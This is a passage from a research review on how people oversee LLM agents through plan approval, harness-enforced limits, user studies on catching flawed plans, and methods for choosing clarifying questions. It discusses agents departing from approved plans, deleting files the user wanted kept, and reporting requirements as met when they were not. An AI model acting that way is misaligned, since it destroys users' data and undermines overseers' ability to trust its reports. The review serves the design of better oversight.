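A good preview therefore combines forms, for example a two-line summary that opens into the full list. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found a few products that do something like this. They surveyed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. Fifteen of the products ask for approval while the agent is running, and most of those prompt for a single command or tool call. Users typically see the raw command, or a bare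 question about whether to allow the action. The more informative displays, such as plans and lists of file changes, accompany the rarer kinds of approval. The coding agent Devin, for instance, asks for approval of the plan and later of the finished code changes. (How well people judge single commands is the subject of a later section.)

### Turning code back into plain language

Dana could also read a translation of the command. Liu and colleagues (2023), in *"What It Wants Me To Say"*, tried this with spreadsheets. Their system used a model to turn a request in ordinary language into Python code, then ran the code and showed the result. It also translated the code back into plain language, in a consistent style, and the user could edit this translation and submit it again. In a study with 24 people, those who saw these translations came to understand what the model could do and how to phrase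 requests for it better than those who got general advice on wording.

For Dana, the command in the table might become "Find every file in Shared that someone last changed in 2025, and delete it permanently." She could replace the last three words with "move it to the archive", and the system would write new code. Because the translation is based on the code, it can reveal a choice the model introduced while writing, such as going by the date of the last change, that an ordinary plan written beforehand might miss. This works only if the translation is faithful, and a model that translates its own code may describe what it was trying to write instead of what the code does.

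Later systems apply the same idea to longer tasks. Feng and colleagues mention an interface by Kazemitabaar and colleagues that lets data analysts edit the model's execution plan, giving them several points to correct it. Magentic-UI also lets people make corrections in plain language, but its steps are written before the code, so they can't show what the code does.

### Why an approved plan can still go wrong

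In Ronacher's description of Claude Code, the model reads the approved plan back from a file and starts working from it. In Vaughan's similar account of Codex, the harness gives the model the plan and later prompts the user about individual commands, according to the user's settings. In both accounts, the plan serves as an instruction to the model, and neither describes the harness checking the model's actions against it.

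Many plans are also too vague for such a comparison. Magentic-UI's plans had a median of two steps on three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues used. If Dana approves "tidy the shared folder, then report back", almost anything the agent does to the folder will fit the plan.

An agent's plan can also change after the user approves it. On WebGames, a set of difficult browser tasks, Magentic-UI had to replan in 52.9 percent of cases. Magentic-UI asks the user again when it replans. In Claude Code, however, approval ends plan mode, and a user who wants to review a new plan has to turn it back on. Suppose the archive is full and Dana's agent decides to make room by deleting the oldest files. Whether the harness asks her first depends on the option she chose when she approved the original plan. If she chose to review each edit herself, it would normally ask. If the classifier was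 unavailable and she chose to accept edits automatically, it would let the agent run `rm`, the command that deletes files, anywhere in its working folder without asking.

Finally, the description may not match the action. A model can write "archive the files" and then produce a command that deletes the originals before it has finished copying them. Information can also get lost between planning and acting. Claude Code has an optional setting that clears the planning conversation from the model's context when the user approves the plan. Anything Dana said during planning that was missing from the plan, such as "leave the templates alone", would then be lost, much as compaction removed Yue's instruction to wait.

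### Holding the agent to the plan

A harness can narrow this gap by using existing components to turn the approved plan into limits that it enforces outside the model. Suppose Dana approves a plan to move 412 listed files from the shared folder to the archive, change nothing else and send no messages. The harness saves the list with each file's size and last-modified date.

The simplest limit restricts where the agent can write. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes Codex profiles that confine edits to selected folders. Such a profile would stop Dana's agent from clearing the neighbouring folder but not from deleting the invoices, because moving a file out of a folder and deleting it both require permission to change that folder.

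To tell the two apart, the harness has to examine each action. Developers who build on Anthropic's Claude Code can supply a function that decides whether a tool call may run. For Dana, the function could allow a move if the file is on the list and the destination is the archive, and refuse everything else. The developer has to choose the permission mode carefully, because in some modes the harness approves calls before they reach the function. Giving the agent a dedicated tool for moving files also helps, because a general-purpose command can run a script, and a deletion inside the script is hard to spot from outside.

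The harness can use the saved details to catch changes after approval. If a colleague edits one of the files before the agent reaches it, the dates no longer match and the harness can leave that file alone. If the agent needs to do something the plan doesn't cover, the harness can pause and show Dana just that addition. Some of these pauses will be false alarms, for instance when the agent only needs to create a missing subfolder, so a narrower plan will interrupt her more often.

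A model could draw up the limits from the plan, but it might leave some out. Wang and colleagues cite AgentSpec, a system for enforcing rules on agents, in which model-written rules covered only about 71 percent of what was needed. Dana is safer if the harness enforces the exact list she approves.

Researchers have more often tested actions against the user's original request than against an approved plan. Among the systems in the survey by Wang and colleagues, Task Shield has a model judge whether each action serves the stated task, and DRIFT derives rules from the request and updates them as the work proceeds. The survey found no product that did this, but Claude Code now has a classifier that blocks actions that go beyond what the user asked for. For Dana, the approved plan is the better standard, because the request to "clear out last year's files" permits deletion and the plan to archive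 them rules it out.

A fixed rule cannot fully check some steps, however carefully the user words them. If the plan includes "tell the team if anything important moves", the harness can check who would receive the message, but Dana or a second model still has to judge whether a file is important.

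## Do people notice when a plan is wrong?

Holding an agent to an approved plan helps Dana only if she would reject a bad plan. If she skims past the word "delete" and clicks approve, the harness will allow the deletion she didn't want.

To measure how often people notice a wrong plan, a researcher needs plans with known faults, sound plans, and a record of which ones people refuse. The sound plans matter because someone who refuses every plan will catch all the faulty ones. Few studies have all three, so much of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as judging a finished answer or following a spreadsheet agent step by step.

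### Rejected plans and caught mistakes

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans the coding agent presents for approval, but only 3 percent of its requests to take a single action. This suggests that many users consider a plan before responding to it.

The figure can't tell us how many mistakes they catch. A catch rate counts only the *mismatched* plans, while a rejection rate covers *all* of them:

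rejection rate = (share of plans that are mismatched × catch rate) + (share of plans that are sound × false alarm rate)

Suppose 20 of every 100 plans misread what the user wants. The 39 rejected plans could include all 20 of those and 19 of the 80 sound ones, a catch rate of 100 percent. They could also include only 3 bad plans and 36 sound ones, a catch rate of 15 percent. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected and approved plans were wrong, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

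The 39 percent may include rejections of good plans by users who thought of something better while reading them. Prompting better ideas is a useful effect of showing plans, but these rejections aren't evidence that people notice mistakes.

The two percentages also come from different situations. People tend to use plan mode for complicated or ambiguous tasks, so a plan probably contains more to object to than a request to run a routine command. A 3 percent rejection rate would be ideal if 3 percent of the requests were unwanted and users refused exactly those. The gap between 39 and 3 percent is consistent with people reading plans more carefully, but also with other explanations. Anthropic separately tested people's attention to single requests by planting dangerous commands, and a later section covers that experiment.

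### Six everyday tasks, three flawed plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested people on plans that the researchers had graded for quality. The 248 participants, recruited online, each worked through six simulated tasks with an agent: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old.

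For each task, the agent wrote a plan of numbered steps and sub-steps, then turned each top-level step into one action, such as a call to the bank's payment function. He and colleagues varied how much participants could do at each stage. About half could edit the plan by adding, deleting, splitting or rewriting steps, while the rest had to accept it as written. Independently of that, about half could supervise the execution. The agent proposed an action for each step, and these participants could let it proceed, give feedback or specify a different action. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people, ranging from those with no involvement to those involved in both stages.

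Three of the original plans were sound and three had a flaw. The currency plan put two trades, buying euros and selling dollars, under a single top-level step. Because the agent took only one action per step, it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The credit card plan had no step for looking up the full card number, although the user had given only the last five digits. The repair plan ended with an unnecessary step to notify the user. The agent had no tool for this, and in the example run it booked the repair a second time instead.

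After reading a plan, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues graded each plan from 1 to 5, using the edited version if there was one. They counted a participant's trust as calibrated if the participant trusted a plan graded 5 or distrusted one graded lower. The score is the share of participants whose trust was calibrated, from 0 to 1. For a flawed plan that nobody could edit, this is the share who distrusted it, which is close to a catch rate. In the groups that could edit, participants who fully repaired a plan and then trusted it also count as calibrated.

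| Task | What was wrong | Calibrated trust in the plan (four groups) | Plan grade, original → edited | Correct result, fully automatic | Correct result, user involved in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | Two trades in one step | 0.11–0.27 | 2.0 → 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card | No step to look up the card | 0.11–0.21 | 3.0 → 2.9 | 78% | 75% |
| Repair | Needless last step | 0.03–0.10 | 3.0 → 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 52% |
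| Alarms | Nothing | 0.80–0.97 | 5.0 → 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 82% |
| Flights | Nothing | 0.82–0.90 | 5.0 → 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound plan, but the agent chose the wrong itinerary | 0.75–0.85 | 5.0 → 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 22% |

### Most people trusted the flawed plans

On the three flawed plans, calibrated trust ranged from 0.03 to 0.27, so most participants trusted plans they should have doubted. Scores on the sound plans were much higher, but this doesn't show good judgement, because anyone who trusts every plan gets those right. Someone who trusted all six original plans would score 0.50 overall, and the four groups averaged 0.50 or 0.51.

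In the two groups that could not edit, participants distrusted plans about 13 percent of the time, whether the plans were flawed or sound. Their distrust was therefore almost no help in identifying flawed plans. If these had been real approvals, the product's usage statistics would have shown a 13 percent rejection rate, which some people might have taken as a sign of careful review.

He and colleagues suspect that the plans were too plausible. Each had a clear numbered structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement", one participant wrote. Another said they had mostly left the default plans alone because they looked fine, but later found that a couple needed more work.

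There are reasons to doubt that these scores show how often people catch mismatches, though. The flaws were in the plans' format or in how they fit the agent's tools. The wording of the currency plan covered both trades that the user wanted, so to see the problem, a participant had to remember from the tutorial that each top-level step produces one action. That is closer to an execution error than to a mismatch. Dana needs no such rule to object to the word "delete". People may well notice more often than these scores suggest when a plan misreads what the user wants.

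Trusting a flawed plan was not always a mistake. The credit card plan led to the right result in 78 percent of fully automatic runs, so participants who trusted it were usually right about the outcome but still counted as miscalibrated. The currency plan is the fairest test of whether people notice a flawed plan, because it never worked unless somebody edited it. In the two groups that could not edit it, 11 percent and 20 percent of people distrusted it.

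The participants were also carrying out somebody else's errands, for a bonus of five pence per good plan or correct result. Dana would have more at stake, and she knows things about her office that are not in any instruction. But the participants could compare the plan with a detailed written request on the screen, whereas Dana's limit about the invoices is not written down anywhere, so she has to think of it while she reads the plan.

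### Editing and supervising

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. The currency plan was the worst of the six. Their edits raised its average grade from 2.0 to 2.3 or 2.4, and its success rate from zero to between 10 and 13 percent. They could have fixed it completely by using a button in the interface to split the overloaded step in two.

The same people made the good plans worse. All three started with a grade of 5 and ended up lower on average. This affected the results of the alarm task, which were correct in 89 to 95 percent of runs when participants could not edit the plan and in 75 to 82 percent when they could. People may have deleted details that the agent needed, since they used the delete button 394 times and the add button 183 times, and several complained that the plans were too detailed. But He and colleagues did not test why the edits did harm.

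Supervising the execution clearly helped on one task, the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, and its second step was to show the user the possible itineraries and let them choose. But the agent usually picked one itself that conflicted with the request. Without supervision, 3 to 6 percent of runs succeeded, compared with 22 to 23 percent when a participant could check each action.

This is the part of the experiment that most resembles a mismatch, and a plan preview could not have exposed it. "Select an itinerary" is a good step, and the conflict arose only once there were actual itineraries to compare with the request. Similarly, "archive last year's files" looks fine until the list of files includes something that Dana's colleagues use every week. Even with the itineraries available, more than three quarters of the supervised runs ended with the wrong trip.

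Across all six tasks, participants who took part in both stages got correct results in 56 percent of runs, compared with 54 percent for the fully automatic agent. People who helped with planning reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and less confidence in the plans. The agent's trouble carrying out plans explains some of the poor results, since about a third of the runs that started from a plan graded 5 still failed. A current model would presumably carry out good plans more reliably, but its bad plans would probably also be more convincing.

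### Planted errors beside a finished draft

A search found no 2026 experiment in which researchers planted a misunderstanding of the user's intent in a plan and required people to approve or refuse the plan before the agent acted. The closest was *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). A cognitive forcing function makes people stop and think before they can continue, in this case by asking them a question about the plan.

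Ghosh and colleagues gave 214 people five writing tasks. For each task, participants saw an AI-written plan and a finished draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. The plan for analysing product reviews had a wrong step, the plan for reorganising the minutes of a council meeting was missing a necessary step, and the plan for summarising a news article had irrelevant extra steps. Participants rated how ready the output was, answered whatever question their group received, rated the output again and wrote feedback. Accepting a plan or draft that contained an error counted as over-reliance.

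One group had to pick a step in the AI's plan and work out the assumptions behind it. A second group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third answered both questions, and a fourth clicked a button to proceed. Over-reliance was lowest in the group that looked for assumptions and highest in the group that answered the what-if question. Only the difference between these two groups was significant, so the comparison doesn't show that asking about assumptions works better than asking nothing.

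A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret because it reverses the original order of the groups. It gives an accuracy of 33 percent for the assumptions group, 52 percent for the group with no question and 58 percent for the what-if group. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe the two analyses as consistent. The ranking of the tasks is also reversed, so the most likely explanation is that somebody mislabelled error rates as accuracy. The adjusted analysis favours the question about assumptions if that explanation is right, and counts against it otherwise.

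The idea still makes sense for a case like Dana's. The question "Step 2 deletes the files. What does that take for granted?" has an obvious answer, that nobody needs the files any more, and this might bring the invoices to mind. In interviews with 12 other people, one participant had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking, then used the question to discover that the plan relied on information missing from the source material.

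The interviews also show why the experiment is only an indirect test of plan previews. With both a plan and a draft on the screen, five of the 12 interviewees looked at the draft first, three consulted the plan only when they needed it, and four started with the plan. People who can see the result have less reason to study the plan, but a preview gives Dana only the plan to check.

### Judging a run after it has finished

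Researchers have looked more closely at how people check an agent's completed work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype that lets users edit a plan before it runs. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

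The first study appears to be the session with the pizza, the recipes and the aquarium tickets described in the previous section. It was the only one of the three studies in which people could change the plan beforehand. The pizza order went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, the recipe search in five of ten and the ticket comparison in ten of twelve. The most common error in the ticket task, which affected six participants, was that the agent failed to find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six noticed, but none of those three got the right answer.

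Again, nobody could have seen this problem in the plan, because looking up the ticket prices was the right thing to do. Even when people did notice a problem, they did not always act on it. One participant saw that the agent had strayed from the aquarium's official website and decided to trust the agent anyway.

In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand and asked people whether the agent's finished answer was correct. A flowchart showed the actions in order, a written summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct and what the agent had assumed. People recognised wrong answers 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the written summary and 65 percent with the specification. Each kind of summary came with different questions, which may explain some of the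 gap.

People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the process looked reasonable or that they would have done it the same way. They gave these reasons most often when they saw the flowchart, which showed little besides the process. A plan preview also describes a process, and a plan can be reasonable for a goal the user doesn't have. For example, "Find last year's files, delete them, report back" is a sensible plan for emptying a folder, but it is wrong if the user wanted to keep the files.

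The third study compared an improved specification with Magentic-UI's ordinary record of the agent's actions. The new interface marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had left it unknown, or a red cross if the agent had contradicted it. It listed assumptions separately and linked every item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each interface. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants could use a web browser to check them.

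| | Ordinary record | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers called wrong | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Time when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The percentages and group sizes that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that people recognised the same number of wrong answers with both interfaces. The slight gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. People recognised wrong answers about 40 seconds sooner with the new interface, but with so few participants the true difference could be zero. The rise in confidence among people who had missed an error was larger, but also uncertain.

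The green ticks may explain part of it. They were based on the agent's own account of what it had done, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw the error marked as a completed check. One participant went ahead because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. Others checked the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and missed the error elsewhere.

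Some of this should carry over to plans that people read in advance. If the model that misread Dana's instruction also writes the list of requirements, the list will probably contain the same misreading. The requirement "Last year's files removed from the shared folder" would be marked as met whether the agent archived the invoices or destroyed them. A list of assumptions is more promising, because Dana can recognise "nobody needs these files any more" as false. Participants in both studies praised the assumptions, and two participants in the second study used them to find errors, but nobody has measured how many mismatched plans people would stop with such a list.

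The catch rate of 13 in 24 is harder to apply to plans. A plan is usually much shorter than the record of a finished run, so a reader may overlook less. But these participants had the answer in front of them, several minutes to check each one and the means to look up facts, and they knew their job was to find errors. Someone who approves a plan between two meetings has none of these advantages. A plan also can't list assumptions that arise only during the work, such as which of the aquarium's different daily prices to use.

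### Checking each step as it happens

If people miss errors both in a plan and in a finished run, it may help to show them the agent's work one step at a time. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* tested this with a system called PISTA. Before it starts, PISTA shows an overview of its planned actions and a list of decisions that the user can edit, such as how to treat missing values. It then pauses whenever it changes data or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, the user sees an explanation, the formula, and the cells it reads and changes. If the user corrects something that later steps depend on, PISTA redoes those steps and keeps the old version for comparison.

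Sixteen people did one task with PISTA and another with a version that lacked these features, made all its changes at once and summarised them. The tasks involved price formulas, revenue calculations and duplicate records. Each had five requirements, and a finance expert had confirmed that both were unambiguous.

Participants met 53 percent of the requirements with PISTA and 50 percent without it. They detected an average of 2.12 issues per session with PISTA and 1.75 without, but these counts include issues that the tool flagged for them, and the paper reports no significance test for the difference. Because the researchers planted no errors, the share of issues that participants caught is unknown.

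PISTA more clearly improved participants' understanding. After using it, they made more relevant points when explaining what the agent had done and why (4.4 on average, compared with 2.9). They could also correct the agent with much shorter instructions, because they could point to the step that had gone wrong instead of describing the whole task again. One formula can fill 500 cells, and people found it easier to check the formula than the cells. Similarly, Dana could check the rule "last changed in 2025" once instead of reading 412 file names, provided she also sees a few of the files it selects.

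PISTA's editable list of decisions is its closest feature to a plan preview. Nine of the 16 participants used it, and five said it flagged discrepancies they would have missed. This is a promising sign for showing people specific choices before the work begins, although the evidence is the participants' own impressions.

Participants also trusted PISTA more, mostly because they could look at each step. Because they had that option, one participant "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking.

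## How can an agent tell that an instruction is unclear and choose a question?

Dana has to find the doubtful step in a plan preview herself, and people often miss such steps. A clarifying question, such as "Should I delete last year's files or archive them?", puts the step in front of her and is hard to skim past. But the agent first has to notice that it doesn't know what she wants, and then pick a question worth her time. Researchers mostly treat these as two problems. They decide whether the agent should ask by estimating how uncertain the model is about the request, and they choose what it should ask by comparing how much the answers to different questions would help.

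### Asking the model whether the request is clear

The method that takes the least work is to have the model judge whether the request is clear before acting on it. This has to be a separate step because models don't reliably act on doubts that they can report. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could tell ambiguous questions from clear ones to some extent, but rarely asked for clarification when their task was simply to answer. Giving them retrieved documents made them ask even less, whether or not the question was ambiguous. This is a concern for agents because they collect context as they work. By the time Dana's agent has listed 412 files, it has plenty of context, but none of it explains what she meant by "clear out".

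A single confidence score doesn't help much because it mixes two kinds of doubt. A shopping agent may have low confidence because the shop sells fifty similar shirts, or because the user asked for "a shirt" and gave no size. It should be careful in the first case and ask in the second. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore had models give separate scores at every step for their confidence in the next action and their uncertainty about the request. The uncertainty score is 0 if only one reading is possible, 0.5 if the user probably has a preference they left out, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent has to ask if this score is 0.5 or above.

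Matsnev tested this with five models on simulated shopping and household chores, after removing details from half of the requests. The method separated complete from incomplete requests better than a single confidence score did, but its results varied between the two kinds of task. GPT-5.1 asked about 48 percent of the incomplete household requests, and 94 percent of the household requests it asked about were incomplete. In the shop, it asked about only 11 percent of the incomplete requests, and most of the requests it asked about were complete. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 cut the share of incomplete household requests it asked about from 48 to 4 percent. A developer who tunes the threshold on one kind of task therefore can't assume that it will work on another.

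Reporting these numbers also seems to distract the model slightly. Average task success was 28.6 percent with a simple confidence score and 27.0 percent with the two numbers. In runs that failed only with the two numbers, the model often reasoned at length about whether the goal was clear and then only briefly about its action.

### Sampling several readings

The harness can run the model several times and check whether it does the same thing, instead of asking it how sure it is. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may follow different reasonable strategies on different runs when the instruction allows several readings. Suppose the harness asks for ten plans for Dana's folder, and eight delete the files while two archive them. The disagreement reveals the ambiguity and gives a rough probability for each reading. The harness has to compare the plans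 by meaning, because "remove the files" and "delete them" are the same plan.

Plans can also differ because the model doesn't know something that Dana couldn't tell it, such as how the archive software works. To tell the two cases apart, one method in Matsnev's survey has the model write several clarified versions of the request and answer each one. If the answers change from version to version, the request is ambiguous, but if repeated answers to the same version vary, the model itself is unsure.

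Sampling adds many model calls, since ten samples at each of fifty steps means 500 calls instead of 50. The samples can also all contain the same mistake. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) gave a model each choice with 20 different prompts, and in some situations it never picked the right option. If nothing leads the model to factor in the accountant, all ten plans may delete the invoices.

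Better detection also doesn't guarantee better results. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) compared several strategies on ambiguous requests, using a simulated user. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, models were right 63.5 percent of the time with no special strategy, 65.7 percent with Self-Ask, and 62.0 percent with Intent-Sim, which scores how uncertain the model is about the user's intent. A strategy that relied heavily on clarification cut wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 on average, but accuracy fell to 59.8 percent. Its conversations were more than twice as long and contained many repeated or irrelevant questions.

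### KnowNo: setting the threshold from examples

The methods so far need a threshold for how much doubt or disagreement is too much. KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues proposed in 2023, sets this threshold using examples with known answers. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's unreliable scores into a set of options with a known chance of containing the right one.

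Ren and colleagues built their method for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In one example, a person says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model reads a description of the scene and writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". It then asks the model which option is correct and uses the probability the model assigns to each letter as that option's score.

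To set the threshold, someone collects *N* situations like those the robot will face and marks the right option in each. Ren and colleagues used 400, which took between an hour and a half and four hours to label. For an allowed failure rate ε, the threshold is the highest score that at least (*N* + 1)(1 − ε) of the right options reach. If the robot should succeed at least 85 percent of the time, 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341, so the threshold is the highest score that at least 341 of the 400 right options reach.

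In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that scores at or above the threshold. If the situation comes from the same source as the examples, the score of its right option is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 positions among theirs. The right option therefore survives with a probability of at least 341/401, which is just over 85 percent. (In practice, Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter threshold, to allow for an unlucky draw of examples.)

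Suppose the threshold is 0.15. If the plastic bowl scores 0.90 and the metal one 0.05, only the plastic bowl is in the set, and the robot picks it up. If they score 0.50 and 0.35, both are in the set, and the robot has to ask which one the person means. Choosing the higher-scoring bowl would be a guess, because the method ensures only that the right option is probably in the set. When the person chooses, the robot goes wrong only if the right option was not in the set, which happens at most 15 percent of the time.

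### What the guarantee covers

The 85 percent is an average over situations, so a robot could succeed with every clear instruction, fail with most of the ambiguous ones and still meet the target. The guarantee also counts all failures equally, so putting the metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as fetching the wrong drink.

The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the examples, the person answers correctly, and the text description includes everything that matters. It also assumes that the robot can carry out the action it chooses, since the method does not limit execution errors. In kitchen trials with a target of 85 percent, the robot chose a right plan 87 percent of the time but completed the task only 76 percent of the time.

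The guarantee also does not limit how many questions the robot asks. The robot asked for help in 67 percent of those kitchen trials. When Ren and colleagues substituted GPT-3.5, whose scores were worse, the robot still met the target but asked for help in 86 percent of trials. Without help, the robot would have chosen a right plan in 62 percent of trials.

Suppose Dana's agent scores deletion at 0.8 and archiving at 0.2. Both options pass a threshold of 0.15, so the agent asks her which she meant, but only deletion passes a threshold of 0.25, so the agent deletes the files without asking. The threshold depends on the 400 examples and the chosen success rate, not on how much Dana would lose if the agent chose wrongly. The method also needs the model's probabilities for individual words, which Matsnev says most commercial services don't provide.

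Later work tries to shrink the set of surviving options or applies the idea elsewhere. *LBAP* (2024) combines the model's confidence with an estimate of whether each action is feasible. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, trained a small model to leave fewer wrong options above the threshold. Before training, the model was confidently wrong so often that it had to ask at every step of some simple grid-world tasks to meet a 95 percent target. Ordinary training cut this to 12.7 percent of steps, and a penalty for surviving wrong options cut it to 9.7 percent. *Conf-Gen* (2026) adapts the method to chatbots, ensuring with a chosen probability that the chatbot has asked enough questions before it answers.

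### Information gained and loss avoided

Once an agent has several things it could ask about, it needs a way to rank them. One way is by how much the answer would reveal. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability of each possible intent. It is 0 if the agent is certain, and 1 bit if there are two equally likely possibilities. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer.

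The other way is to ask how much better the agent would act if it knew the answer:

expected loss avoided = (expected loss of the best action now) − (average expected loss of the best action after the answer)

Decision theorists call this the value of information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966).

A question can reveal something about the user without helping the agent choose what to do. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers wouldn't help the agent choose, but asking about an arrival deadline could.

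Dana's agent doesn't know whether to archive or delete her files, or whether to tell the team. Suppose it estimates a 0.2 chance that she wants the files archived and a 0.5 chance that she wants the team told. If it deletes files she wanted to keep, she would lose 100 minutes, for instance getting invoices sent again. If it archives files she wanted gone, she would lose 5 minutes deleting them herself. If it makes the wrong choice about telling the team, she would lose 2 minutes either way.

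| | "Delete or archive?" | "Should I tell the team?" |
|---|---|---|
| Information gained | 0.72 bits | 1 bit |
| Expected loss of each choice without asking | Delete: 0.2 × 100 = 20 minutes; archive: 0.8 × 5 = 4 minutes | Tell: 0.5 × 2 = 1 minute; don't tell: 1 minute |
| Expected loss after the answer | 0 | 0 |
| Expected loss avoided by asking | 4 minutes | 1 minute |

An agent that ranks questions by how much information it expects to gain would ask about the team, because the two possible answers are equally likely. If it ranked them by expected loss, it would ask about deletion instead, because the answer would reduce that loss four times as much.

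Most of the protection, however, comes from choosing the safe default. An agent that acts on the most likely reading deletes the files, with an expected loss of 20 minutes. Archiving them instead reduces the expected loss to 4 minutes without asking Dana anything, and asking her removes those 4. The question would matter more if there were no safe default. Suppose Dana might be legally required to destroy the files, so that wrongly archiving them would also lose 100 minutes. Deleting would then be the better guess, and asking would save an expected 20 minutes.

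The agent's uncertainty is a poor guide to the value of asking about deletion. If the chance that Dana wants the files archived were 0.5, her answer would provide one bit of information but save only 2.5 minutes, because archiving would be right half the time. If the chance were 0.05, her answer would provide only 0.29 bits but save 4.75 minutes. An agent that asks only when it is less than 90 percent sure would delete the files without asking in the second case.

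An agent should ask only if the gain exceeds the cost of asking. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a version of this rule that compares the cost with information gain. But the cost is in Dana's time and the gain is in bits, so someone has to decide how many minutes a bit is worth, and the answer depends on what the bit is about. With loss avoided, both sides are in minutes. If reading and answering a question takes Dana two minutes, the agent should ask about deletion and decide about the team by itself. (A later section works out the cost of interruptions.)

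The calculation covers only the possibilities on the agent's list. Dana might want the invoices and templates archived and everything else deleted. If the agent offered only "delete" and "archive", it would not learn this unless she volunteered it, which is a good reason to include something like KnowNo's fifth option.

### Where the numbers come from

In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the model lists the user's possible intents and estimates the probability of each, since nobody supplies these probabilities. For each candidate question, it predicts how likely each answer is and revises the probabilities of the intents as if it had received that answer. A program then computes the loss that each question would avoid and subtracts a fixed penalty for asking. The agent asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive, and otherwise acts.

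Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the rivals for each condition. Simply telling the model to ask when necessary worked less well and less consistently. One test mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. With 0.05 points deducted per question, the method scored 5.01 and the best rival scored 3.65.

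With a penalty of 0.20 points per question, the method scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the rule should never do worse on average than asking nothing, so the model probably overestimated how much the answers would help. Its probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals. The experiments also supplied the possible actions, the candidate questions and the value of each outcome. Dana's agent would have to work out by itself that losing an invoice is far worse than keeping an old memo.

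### Learning from what happens after asking

Researchers can also train a model to ask good questions, but choosing the reward raises the same issue as before. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rewards a model when an answer shifts its beliefs towards the user's true goal. CLEAT, which Huang, Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, rewards a model for better results.

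During training, the system stops at some point in a task and continues from there in two ways. In some runs the agent first asks a particular question, such as one about the budget, and a simulated user answers. In the others the agent carries on as it normally would, and may ask questions of its own. The difference between the average results is the value of the question:

value of a question = average result after asking − average result after proceeding

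A small additional model, the controller, learns to predict this value, while the agent learns from the results of the runs. The two train together because a question's value depends on what the agent would do with and without the answer. Asking about deletion saves 20 minutes if Dana's agent would otherwise have deleted the files, 4 minutes if it has learned to archive them by default, and nothing if it ignores the answer. In use, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero.

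Huang, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and compared CLEAT with 13 other approaches in ten settings. CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten. On a travel task, it succeeded 63.7 percent of the time, compared with 50.5 percent for the next best approach. It correctly judged whether a request needed clarification 84.0 percent of the time, compared with 77.5 percent. Several of its other leads were under two points and could be due to chance.

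Methods that ask a question whenever a score passes a threshold did well in some settings and badly in others. One such method, which scores how ambiguous a request is, raised success on the travel task from 26.7 to 46.2 percent but lowered it from 49.1 to 20.3 percent in a test called Telepathy. In all six settings, training that favoured questions with a high predicted value worked better than training that favoured informative ones. In two of the six, favouring informative questions was worse than not favouring any. Informative questions may have used up turns that the agent needed for the work.

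CLEAT chooses from a fixed menu of questions, and its training needs a simulated user who can go through the same conversation many times. Even after training, when requests had missing information, the agent gave the right answer 48.4 percent of the time but obtained every missing detail in only 34.9 percent of tasks.

### Questions the user can answer

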